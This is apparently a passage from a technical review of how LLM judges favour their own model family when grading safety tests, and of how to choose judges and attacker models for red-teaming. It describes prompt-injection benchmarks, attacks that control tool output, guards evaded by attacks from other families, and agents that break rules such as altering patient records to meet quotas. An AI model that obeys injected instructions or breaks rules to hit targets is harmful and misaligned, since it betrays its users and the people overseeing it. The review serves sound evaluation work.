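Favouritism could also be stronger in safety grading because each developer trains its models on its own idea of what is harmful, and a judge applies that idea when it grades. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges, some general-purpose and some built for safety grading. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety departed from their prior assumptions. If a developer's training treats forwarding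 a client list to a private address as harmless, its models will tend to do this as targets and pass it as judges, even if the tester's rubric forbids it. Training will also have removed much of the behaviour that the developer does consider harmful, so a disproportionate share of the remaining violations will be ones that a judge from the same family would excuse.

This argument is plausible, but none of the studies below tests the mechanism. They measure only whether judges are more lenient towards their own family.

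### What a small shift in the success rate can hide

Most of these studies report differences in the rate of violations, which look smaller than the differences in miss rate behind them. The email example ignored false alarms, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a critique of how researchers compare attack success rates, counts them too. If a share α of attempts truly succeeds, then

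expected success rate = α × (share of violations caught) + (1 − α) × (share of harmless records flagged)

Suppose two targets each break the rule in 20% of attempts, and a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless records. If the judge catches 90% of the violations by an unrelated target, it reports a violation rate of 18% + 4% = 22%. If it catches only 80% of the violations by a target from its own family, it reports 16% + 4% = 20%. A ten-point difference in miss rate therefore produces only a two-point difference in the reported violation rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's accuracy for each target separately.

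### Three judges on 2,996 agent records

*INFUSE* tested 19 agents on files and web content containing hidden instructions. GPT-4o-mini was one of those agents and also graded every run. To check whether this affected the grades, Nguyen and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash regrade 2,996 of the records with the same rubric. Like Awuni and colleagues, they kept the targets fixed and compared the judges.

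| Records from | GPT-4o-mini's compromise rate minus the mean of the other two judges |
|---|---|
| GPT agents | −1.0 points |
| All other agents | +1.5 points |
| Difference, before rounding | −2.4 points |

GPT-4o-mini was slightly stricter than the other judges when grading unrelated agents and slightly more lenient when grading GPT agents. The 2.4-point difference is the estimate of favouritism. This estimate includes both self-preference and family bias, because the GPT agents included GPT-4o-mini itself.

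Seven of the benchmark's 14 non-GPT models come from the same families as the other two judges, Claude and Gemini. If every judge lowered the compromise rates of models from its own family by b points, the average of the Claude and Gemini judges would fall by b/4 across the non-GPT agents, and GPT-4o-mini would look stricter there by the same amount. The table's difference would then be 1.25 × b, so b would be about 1.9 points if the sample had the same mix of models as the benchmark.

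Success rates across the 19 agents ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, although a cost limit cut short the runs behind the lowest figure, and the next lowest was 8.4%. A shift of 2.4 points is small compared with that range. Adding it to the scores of all five GPT models would leave the nine most vulnerable agents in the same order. Lower down, where scores are closer together, GPT-3.5 Turbo would rise from 13th to 10th most vulnerable, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5 Nano would each move up one place. The GPT agents' average success rate was about 20%, so if the shift came entirely from missed violations, GPT-4o-mini's miss rate would be about ten points higher for its own family.

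GPT-4o-mini was also inconsistent, giving the same verdict on 90.2% of 388 records when Nguyen and colleagues ran it a second time. Different judges agreed on 93.5% to 94.8% of the larger sample, so repeating the same judge changed verdicts at least as often as switching to another family. The 2.4 points still matter, because random changes go in both directions and largely cancel out over thousands of records, whereas a bias does not.

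The noise makes it harder to tell whether the bias is real, and Nguyen and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. If about a quarter of the records came from GPT agents and all the records were independent, the judges' disagreement rates imply a margin of error of a little under two points. Runs on the same task are unlikely to be independent, so the true margin is probably wider, and an effect of zero is hard to rule out.

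GPT-4o-mini's missed detections were a bigger problem than favouritism. In a sample chosen to include many disputed records, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which human annotators said the agent had complied with the injected instruction.

### Child safety and crisis support

The clearest sign of favouritism in safety grading comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to prompts that involve risks to children. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded responses from several models, including their own, and produced 7,489 usable verdicts. A logistic regression estimated how the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict depended on the judge, the model that wrote the response, and whether the two came from the same family. The judge and model terms control for how severe each judge is and how good each model's responses are overall, much like the regression for chat answers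 in the previous section.

The same-family coefficient was −0.350, which multiplies the odds of an "unacceptable" verdict by about 0.70. If unrelated judges would reject half of a model's responses, a judge from its family would reject about 41%. If they would reject 20%, it would reject about 15%. The effect isn't negligible, but it is smaller than the differences between models, since the coefficient for GPT-5.4's responses was 1.834 on the same scale. The p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁹ may exaggerate the certainty, because the data can include up to three verdicts on the same response. A single coefficient for all three judges also can't show whether they were equally lenient.

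*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how models support people in crisis, found no comparable favouritism. Three judges scored 25 models, and a simple additive model separated each judge's leniency from each target's quality. Any difference these two factors don't explain in a judge's scores for its own family may be favouritism.

| Judge | Leniency towards all models | Remainder for its own family |
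|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −0.016 | +0.012 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.075 | −0.009 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.059 | −0.004 |

Llama 4 Maverick gave itself much higher scores than the other judges did, but this doesn't suggest self-preference, because it scored every model generously and still ranked itself last of the 25. With only three judges, this method counts part of any favouritism as quality and leaves 64% of it in the remainder. Correcting for that would raise Claude's figure to about 0.019, still well below the largest remainder elsewhere in the grid, 0.058.

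A similar check on emotional-support conversations is too coarse to add much. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found no judge that inflated its own family's scores by two points or more on a scale of 1 to 10, although their Qwen judge slightly favoured Qwen models. A one-point bias would fall below that threshold but could easily decide a ranking. The judges also rated the quality of support, not whether a model broke a rule.

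### When the agent should have stopped

The best evidence against a general family bias comes from *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether agents know when not to act. Its 263 tasks come in pairs. In one version the agent should do what the user asks, and in the other a small change, such as a missing booking code or a conflicting record, means it should stop or ask. GPT-5.4 judged from the agent's final message whether it had held back. Because GPT models were also under test, Liu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 rejudge about 520 responses from each of three targets.

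In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of pairs in which the agent handled both versions correctly, and the second is the percentage of should-stop tasks it handled correctly.

| Judge | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 / 79.1 | 52.6 / 61.3 | 59.4 / 65.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8 / 79.5 | 51.2 / 60.9 | 55.1 / 64.2 |
| GLM-5 | 61.2 / 80.2 | 55.2 / 62.5 | 64.2 / 70.8 |

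Liu and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.4 favoured its family, since its score for GPT-5.5 lay between those of the other two judges. The calculation used for *INFUSE* supports this conclusion. On complete pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 0.6 points below the average of the other judges for GPT-5.5 and, on average, for the two unrelated targets, so the estimated favouritism is zero. On should-stop tasks alone, the estimate is 1.1 points in GPT-5.5's favour, or about three responses out of 260.

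Claude Haiku 4.5 looks less neutral by the same calculation. It favoured Claude Opus 4.7 by just over 3 points on complete pairs and by 2.3 points on should-stop tasks. Much of this gap arises because Haiku graded Gemini unusually harshly, so with only three targets the gap is weak evidence of family bias. But it shows why one shouldn't assume that the outside judge is the neutral one.

Part of the test leaves the judge little room for favouritism. In about half of the pairs, the task involves an action that changes something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. For the should-stop tasks in these pairs, a program checks the log and fails the agent if it took the forbidden action, whatever the judge concludes from the final message. A test that relied on the judge alone would leave more room for favouritism.

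GPT-5.4 also agreed with human annotators more often than the alternatives did, matching the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses, compared with 94.2% for GLM-5 and 87.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison somewhat favours GPT-5.4, because Liu and colleagues had revised the judge's instructions over several rounds of reviewing GPT-5.4's output and then gave the same instructions to the other two. Even so, replacing GPT-5.4 with Haiku to get an independent judge would have removed no measurable bias and made the verdicts less accurate.

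### Leaving out a model's verdict on itself

A panel can avoid self-preference by excluding each judge's scores for its own runs. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, which tests whether agents break rules to reach a performance target, for example by altering patient records to meet a recruitment quota. The pressure to break rules came from the task, not an attacker. GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded runs from 12 models on a scale of 0 to 5, where 3 or more meant an intentional violation. The final score was the median of all four judges' scores, or of the other three when one of the judges was the target.

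Including the self-judgments would have changed the labels of 6 of the 318 runs concerned (1.9%), all from violation to safe, and would not have changed the ranking of the models. In one of the six, GPT-5.5 and Grok each gave GPT-5.5's run a 0, while Claude and Gemini each gave it a 3. The median of all four scores is 1.5, which counts as safe, but without GPT-5.5's own score it is 3, a violation.

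The scoring rule explains much of why the six changes all went in the same direction, which Li and colleagues take as confirmation of self-preference. In all six runs, the judges had split two against two. When four judges split evenly, the median score is usually below 3, so the run counts as safe. Removing a judge that voted "safe" then changes the label to a violation, whereas removing one that voted "violation" usually leaves it safe. A change in the other direction needs an unusual set of scores, such as two 2s and two 4s.

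For the same reason, a violation normally needs two votes out of three to count when the target is one of the four judge models, but three out of four when it is any other model. The effect is small, since only 3.5% of runs produced an even split, but using the same number of judges for every target would avoid it.

A better test compares how each judge graded its own runs with how it graded other models' runs. The figures below are the violation rate according to each judge minus the rate according to the median of the other three judges, in percentage points.

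| Judge | On its own runs | On other models' runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −3.8 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.5 | +4.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Gemini had the largest gap on its own runs, but it was also somewhat lenient towards other models. GPT-5.5 and Grok were stricter than their peers with other models and more lenient with themselves, as one would expect from self-preference. But each model had only about 80 runs, so the gaps in the first column amount to three runs for Grok, two for GPT-5.5 and four for Gemini. Li and colleagues don't claim that the differences are statistically significant. Claude's result is little evidence either way, because the other judges found no violations in its runs for it to excuse.

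Excluding self-judgments also does not remove family bias. GPT-5.5 still graded two other OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, and the benchmark reports no separate check for favouritism within a model family. No human verified the labels, so an error shared by all four judges would remain.

The judges in this benchmark read their own runs as material in a separate request. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models often rate a risky action as less risky when it appears in their own earlier turn of a conversation. Simply telling them that they wrote it has only a very weak effect. A model should therefore not grade its own actions in the conversation where it took them.

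### Size, direction and untested categories

When these studies find an effect, the judge is usually less likely to report violations by itself or its own model family. Most estimates of the effect are between zero and about seven percentage points on the violation rate, and the larger ones come from few runs. An effect of this size is enough to reverse the ranking of two targets with similar scores, but not to make a very vulnerable target look safe.

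The wording of the judge's instructions can matter much more than the judge's family. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve versions of a judge prompt, and the measured rate of harmful responses varied by up to 24.2 points. Even rewording a prompt without changing its approach moved the rate by up to 20.1 points. These are the largest gaps among many comparisons, so comparing them directly with an average family effect is unfair. But a tester who changes the judge's family and prompt at the same time can't attribute the change in results to family.

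The evidence is stronger for self-preference than for family bias. *CAREBench* and the constraint-violation benchmark mainly show how judges treat their own outputs, and *INFUSE* groups a judge's own outputs with those of other models from the same family. Only the re-judging in *AGENTABSTAIN* isolates the treatment of other models in the family, and it covers two pairs of models.

These studies also omit many of the categories that red teams care about most. None measures own-family leniency for help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, for extremist material or hate speech, or for financial and legal advice. *INFUSE* includes five kinds of agent compromise, from data theft to supply-chain attacks, but reports a single figure for all of them. An average may be misleading because judges are more reliable in some categories than in others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across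 Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better at recognising explicit harm such as violence. If a judge relies on its developer's idea of harm when the rule is unclear, favouritism should be greatest in the categories where judges are least reliable.

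## Deciding what counts as a different family

The simplest way to find a judge from another family is to pick one from another developer, but the developer's name is only a rough guide to whether the judge has a particular reason to be lenient towards the target. Different causes of leniency may call for different judges. If judges favour text that they find easy to predict, the tester needs one that finds the target's text no easier to predict than other models' text. If judges pass a related model's failures because they would have made the same mistakes, the tester needs one that makes different mistakes.

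### Familiar text and recognised style

The best evidence that familiarity is a cause comes from Awuni and colleagues, who found that the family effect shrank by 61% once they controlled for how predictable the text was. Pombal and colleagues tested the idea on nine open-weight judges. They sorted all outputs by how predictable each was to the judge, then recalculated the self-preference ratio within the most predictable quarter. If familiarity were the whole explanation, judges should be equally lenient towards equally familiar text from other models, and the ratio should be about 1. It was 0.94 for instruction-following and 1.03 for medical criteria, but 1.48 for code, with an interval of 1.10 to 2.61.

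Something other than familiarity therefore seems to influence the judge, at least on code. The test isn't conclusive, because the band was wide, covering a quarter of all outputs, and the judge's own outputs may still have been the most familiar in it. A tester who suspects familiarity can measure how predictable the target's records are to each candidate judge, but this requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

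Judges may also favour their own outputs because they recognise their own style. Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine judges whether they had written each output. On code, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly claimed as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to recognise. The gap was smaller on medical criteria (1.01 and 0.78) and negligible on instruction-following (1.16 and 1.09). The gap on code doesn't show that recognition causes leniency, since a judge may be more likely to claim a program it finds convincing.

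Recognition is also a poor explanation for family bias. It would require a judge to mistake a related model's output for its own, or at least detect the relationship, but the next experiment suggests that judges can favour a related model without being able to identify it.

### Training on another model's outputs

In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues trained their own related models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, each on the answers of one of these teachers. They started from versions with no instruction training to keep out the influence of other models. Two students with different teachers then answered the questions in two benchmarks, and both teachers judged which student's answers were better.

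The leakage score for one student is

(win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

and the reported score is the mean for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. For two equally good students, the score is simply the gap between the judges in percentage points.

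With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Qwen students produced the same pattern. The score near zero doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair judges, because they would get the same score if both liked one student's style equally well.

Li and colleagues then varied how the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data, using the Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

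| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| That model had learned from the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| That model had learned from the judge's outputs, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series | 2.8% |

In the two inheritance rows, one Mistral model learned from the judge's outputs and then generated the training data for a second. The judge favoured this second-generation student almost as much as a direct one. In the family rows, the judges were instead GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, or the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Weaker judging may explain some of the drop in the last row, because a judge that picked winners at random would also score zero.

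So a model from another company that was trained on the judge's outputs can be more closely related to the judge, for this purpose, than a model from the judge's own developer. This training, called distillation, is the main reason that having a different developer is not enough for a model to count as a different family.

The effect is probably smaller in commercial models. These students were small and learned only from one teacher's answers, and the relation tests used a pair of teachers with strong leakage. When Li and colleagues mixed in data from other sources, the score fell as the teacher's share of the data fell, although they found no safe threshold. The score was only 5.2% when the student learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of answers instead of copying its answers.

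Style seems to account for part of the preference. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and between Llama and Gemini from 18.8% to 14.6%. Removing formatting had about the same effect. Yet the judges couldn't identify their own students' answers. Their accuracy was between 30% and 53%, when guessing would give about 50%. A small trained classifier told the three teachers' students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers did contain clear traces of their teachers. Because a judge can favour text without recognising its source, asking a candidate judge whether it recognises the target's text is not a useful way to screen it.

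### The same wrong answers

A judge that doesn't favor a related model's style may still miss that model's errors because it makes the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, HELM and Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. They then used a regression to estimate which factors raised that rate.

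| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Same wrong option, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 33% | 13% |
| Added by having the same developer | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added by having the same architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

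The last row adds up three coefficients from the regression. On HELM, accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the developer and the architecture each mattered more. Shared training doesn't account for all the agreement above random guessing, because some wrong options are likely to mislead almost any model. But those options don't explain why models from the same developer agree more often than others.

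Models from different developers can make nearly the same errors. Text Unicorn from Google and Palmyra X V3 from Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. For two Llama models with a documented relationship, one built on the other's text-only line, the figure was 97%. A tester who chose judges by developer would have accepted the Google model as a judge for the Writer model and rejected one Llama model as a judge for the other, although the first pair was slightly more alike.

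Kim and colleagues also used strong models as judges, each marking the other models against its own answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was largest for models from the judge's own developer. Judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

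### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models will agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option, averaged over all questions. If the models' probabilities for each option are available, the measure uses them; otherwise each model's chosen option counts as certain. Expected agreement is what two independent models would reach. With accuracies a₁ and a₂ and k options per question, it is

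a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If both are right on 70 questions, both are wrong on 10, and they pick the same wrong option on 8 of those 10, observed agreement is 0.78 and the similarity is (0.78 − 0.653) / 0.347, or 0.37. If they had picked the same wrong option on only 2 of the 10, the similarity would be 0.19, even though a simple count of shared failures would be 10 in both cases.

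Goel and colleagues used this measure to compare nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The judges marked free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key, while the researchers measured similarity on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, both inside and outside their family. The correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the graded model's accuracy.

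A judge without an answer key will pass a wrong answer that matches its own, so this favouritism needn't involve taste. The finding therefore applies most directly to tests where the judge must decide for itself what counts as a violation. It should matter less when the judge is given the door code, though Goel and colleagues didn't test that. They also note that their evidence is correlational and their measure doesn't yet work for free text.

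### Predicting shared failure from ordinary text

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to get round the need for answer keys. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. If a response from one model helps the program compress a response from the other, the two share patterns. For compressed sizes C, the distance between texts x and y is

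(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each response compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Some of that distance only reflects which characters the models use, so Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distance again and removed the part that the shuffled version explained.

They then tested whether the remaining distance predicted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. They estimated chance agreement from the other 36 models' errors on each question, which accounts for wrong options that many models choose. Models that were further apart shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. The average rank correlation was −0.216 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, with an interval of −0.309 to −0.122.

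A correlation of that size accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation in rank, so it predicts little about any particular pair. The correction for shuffled text is essential, because the uncorrected distance had a slight correlation in the wrong direction. Tieman and Markou studied models answering questions, not agents using tools, and didn't test whether choosing distant models improves a panel or a review. For now, the method could help shorten a long list of candidates when there are no labelled records, but it can't replace labelled records.

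### Checking lineage and error overlap

A tester can use this evidence to record the lineage of the target and each candidate judge: the developer, the series, the base model, any model it was fine-tuned from, and any model whose outputs it was trained on. The tester then ranks candidates with a documented link to the target last, including those from other companies.

Most entries will have gaps because, as Li and colleagues note, most developers do not disclose their training data. These gaps should be marked "unknown", not "unrelated". Pombal and colleagues think that most models are probably related to some degree through distillation or similar training data, and say that how best to measure this is an open question. Checking lineage can therefore rule a candidate out, but it can't establish that the candidate is unrelated.

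The next step is to measure error overlap. People label a set of records from earlier tests, and the target and all the candidates grade them with the same rubric. The target acts as a judge only for this purpose. With two possible verdicts (k = 2), Goel and colleagues' measure depends only on how often the two models are right or wrong together. In this invented example, the target misjudges 40 of 200 records.

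| Candidate | Known lineage | Errors | Errors shared with target | Shared errors expected by chance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Same developer as target | 28 | 18 | 5.6 | 0.44 |
| Q | Other developer, training data undisclosed | 24 | 15 | 4.8 | 0.38 |
| R | Other developer, training data undisclosed | 26 | 8 | 5.2 | 0.10 |
| S | Other developer, training data published | 70 | 16 | 14.0 | 0.05 |

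Lineage alone can't separate Q from R, but Q shares nearly as many of the target's errors as the target's relative does. S has the lowest similarity and the cleanest lineage record, but it makes so many errors that it shares twice as many with the target as R does. R is the best choice. The tester should first set a minimum accuracy, then look for low overlap. Counting missed violations separately from false alarms also makes sense.

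The labelled records should resemble the real test, because the overlap in judges' errors can change with the material. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran five small open-weight models as judges, each with two prompts. On one dataset, the correlation between a single model's errors under its two prompts was 0.08 lower than the correlation between different models' errors. On another, it was 0.19 higher.

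The set also has to produce enough errors. A candidate that is right 95% of the time makes only 10 mistakes in 200 records, and it would share two of them with the target in this example by chance alone. Using more records or harder ones helps.

The procedure assumes that the target's mistakes as a judge indicate which violations it will commit as an agent, because both come from the same idea of what is harmful. None of these studies has tested this assumption. If it is wrong, low overlap still shows that the candidate doesn't reason much like the target, but it is weaker evidence of whether the candidate will excuse the target's behaviour.

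### When the strongest judges are the most alike

However, candidates like R may not exist. On both leaderboards, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared only models from different developers. The most accurate judges may therefore all share the target's blind spots, and any that don't may be too weak to use.

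The most recent evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who found that leading models from different developers often make the same errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time on a general benchmark. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that accuracy, a correlation of 0.56 means that each judge repeats about 60% of another's errors. Across all six leading models tested, the correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different developers and 0.40 for pairs within the Gemini family. Between a leading model and a small open-weight one, it was 0.07. Shared errors are also why the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much information as two independent judges.

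Wrong labels in the benchmark could account for some of this. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that two excellent judges make independent mistakes on 3% of the items. Both judges will usually contradict the wrong labels, and each time they do, it will count as a shared error. Each judge would then appear to be about 92% accurate, and their errors would have a correlation of 0.59, very close to the reported figures. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly mattered, but they tested this with the open-weight judges, whose many real errors would mask the false ones. So we can't tell from the published correlations how alike the strongest judges are. People should recheck any record on which all the strong candidates disagree with the label before the tester counts it as a shared error.

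But even if the correlations are accurate, they don't justify switching to a weak judge. If the target would be right 92% of the time as a judge, a second strong model with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.56 would share its errors on about 4.8% of items. An open-weight judge with 66% accuracy and a correlation of 0.07 would share them on about 3.6%. Per hundred items, switching to the weaker judge would remove about one shared error but raise the judge's total errors from 8 to 34.

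The weaker judges may be more useful as an addition to the leading ones. On 300 pairs of answers labelled for safety, the leading models lost most of their advantage. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 65% for the open-weight judges, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Adding the five open-weight judges to all six leading ones raised majority-vote accuracy from 67.3% to 71.3%. The difference is only 12 pairs, and the labels may again be part of the problem, since people often disagree about which of two answers is safer.

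## Choosing the attacker model

The attacker's model family may affect which weaknesses a test finds, but not how the judge scores them. A poor choice of attacker is harder to fix than a poor choice of judge. If the judge was too lenient, the testers can have another model regrade the stored records, but regrading can't reveal a leak that the attacker never triggered.

The argument for using an attacker from another family is that its habits and blind spots differ from the target's. A model tends to write certain kinds of message, and the target's developer may already have trained the whole family to resist the kinds its own models write. On the other hand, an attacker from the target's own family may be better able to find the target's weaknesses. If the two models share training data and post-training, they may well treat the same requests as legitimate.

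Both arguments may be right about the same target, since an attacker model from the target's own family could find some weaknesses and one from a different family could find others. Real adversaries can also use whichever model works best.

### Telling kinship from skill

Suppose a Claude attacker breaks a Claude target more often than a GPT attacker does. It may know the target's weaknesses, or it may just be the better attacker. To separate the two, the testers also need to run both attackers against a GPT target. If a success rate is roughly the sum of the attacker's skill, the target's weakness and a bonus for attacking one's own family, then

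2 × own-family bonus = (Claude on Claude − GPT on Claude) − (Claude on GPT − GPT on GPT)

With hypothetical success rates of 30% and 20% against the Claude target, and 25% and 22% against the GPT target, the bonus is (10 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 points. A negative bonus would mean attackers from outside the target's family do better. The formula works poorly when success rates are close to 0% or 100%, because the rates can't differ much there.

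None of the studies below reports all four rates, so each answers only part of the question.

### A guard trained on one family's attacks

The results of *AgentRedBench* suggest that models from different families write noticeably different attacks. Its developers trained a guard, a small classifier that reads what an agent's tools return and flags attacks before the agent sees them. The attacks in its training data all came from two Claude models, and the developers then tested it on new attacks from three families.

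| Attacks written by | Number of attacks | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 133 | 99.2% | 1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 269 | 85.5% | 39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90 | 90.0% | 9 |

These figures measure only the guard's performance. They don't show that GPT-5.4-mini's attacks were more likely to make an agent break a rule, because an attack can be unusual enough to get past the guard and still have no effect on the agent.

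The Claude attacks came through four business services that the guard hadn't seen in training, while the others covered all 24 services in the benchmark. That should have made the Claude attacks harder to catch, so it doesn't explain the gap. But the samples also contained different mixes of attack types, which might explain it.

The result matters most when the system under test includes such a guard. Testers who attack the guard with the model family that supplied its training data could conclude that it misses about 1% of attacks, when it misses 10% to 15% of those from other families. At least one attacker should therefore come from a family that didn't supply the guard's training attacks, whichever family the target belongs to.

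The choice of attacker can also affect which scenarios end up in a benchmark. *AgentRedBench* ran trials with Haiku as both attacker and target, and kept only the scenarios in which the target failed at least once. Many of the rejected scenarios were faulty, but this filter would also remove any in which Haiku's attacks failed and another attacker's could have succeeded.

### Sixteen successes or fifteen

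*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) changed the attacker's model family and kept everything else fixed. Models wrote rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence couldn't settle. An attacker then wrote an answer designed to score well, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored it against the rubric, and Claude Opus 5 checked whether the answer claimed more than the evidence supported. An attack succeeded if its answer overclaimed and still scored at least as high as an honest one. The target was therefore a written rubric, not a model that could respond to the attacker.

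Claude Opus 5 wrote the rubrics for 45 difficult questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each attacked all of them.

| | GPT-5.5 succeeded | GPT-5.5 failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 succeeded | 12 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 failed | 3 | 26 |

Opus 5 succeeded on 16 of the 45 rubrics and GPT-5.5 on 15, but this doesn't prove that they are equally good attackers. They had the same result on 38 rubrics, which can't show which is stronger, so the comparison depends on the other seven. With so few, only a split of seven to none would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for the change in success rate from Opus 5 to GPT-5.5 runs from −13.3 to +8.9 percentage points, so GPT-5.5 could plausibly be worse by six rubrics or better by four.

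Attackers with similar totals can also succeed on different rubrics. Together, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 exploited 19 rubrics, three more than Opus 5 did alone. Some of that gain is probably luck. When Qin and colleagues ran the same rubrics through the same pipeline twice, 3 of 22 verdicts (14%) changed. The two attackers disagreed at a similar rate, on 7 of 45 (16%), so a second run with Opus 5 might have added nearly as many new successes as GPT-5.5 did.

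The questions may also have favoured Opus. Qin and colleagues selected them because an Opus attacker had already beaten the rubrics of at least two of three other models.

The next test kept GPT-5.5's 45 attacks and changed only the model that made the final check. Claude Opus 5 counted 15 successes, Gemini 3.8 Flash 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34. Changing the verifier moved the total by as much as 19, compared with one when the attacker was changed earlier. No human labelled these answers, so it isn't clear which verifier was right. A tester who changed both models at once couldn't have told which one caused the difference.

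### Capability or family

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) compared attackers from four model families. The attacker controlled part of the output of one of the target's tools and tried to make the target call a different, unrelated tool. A program checked whether the target had made the specified call with the right details, so a judge's favouritism couldn't affect the result. The requested actions were harmless in themselves, which gave the attackers less reason to refuse.

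The table shows how many scenarios each attacker broke within 150 queries to the target. The second column is the attacker's score on ExploitBench, a separate test of offensive cybersecurity skill.

| Attacker | ExploitBench score | Success against Gemini 3.6 Flash | Success against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 97.0% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 89.4% | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 91.0% | 3.3% |
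| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 24.7% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.3% | 83.0% | 0.9% |

Against both Gemini targets, the order of the attackers roughly follows their ExploitBench scores. If family mattered most, Gemini 3.8 Flash should have outperformed the three attackers from other families, but it did about as well as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the one closest to it in capability.

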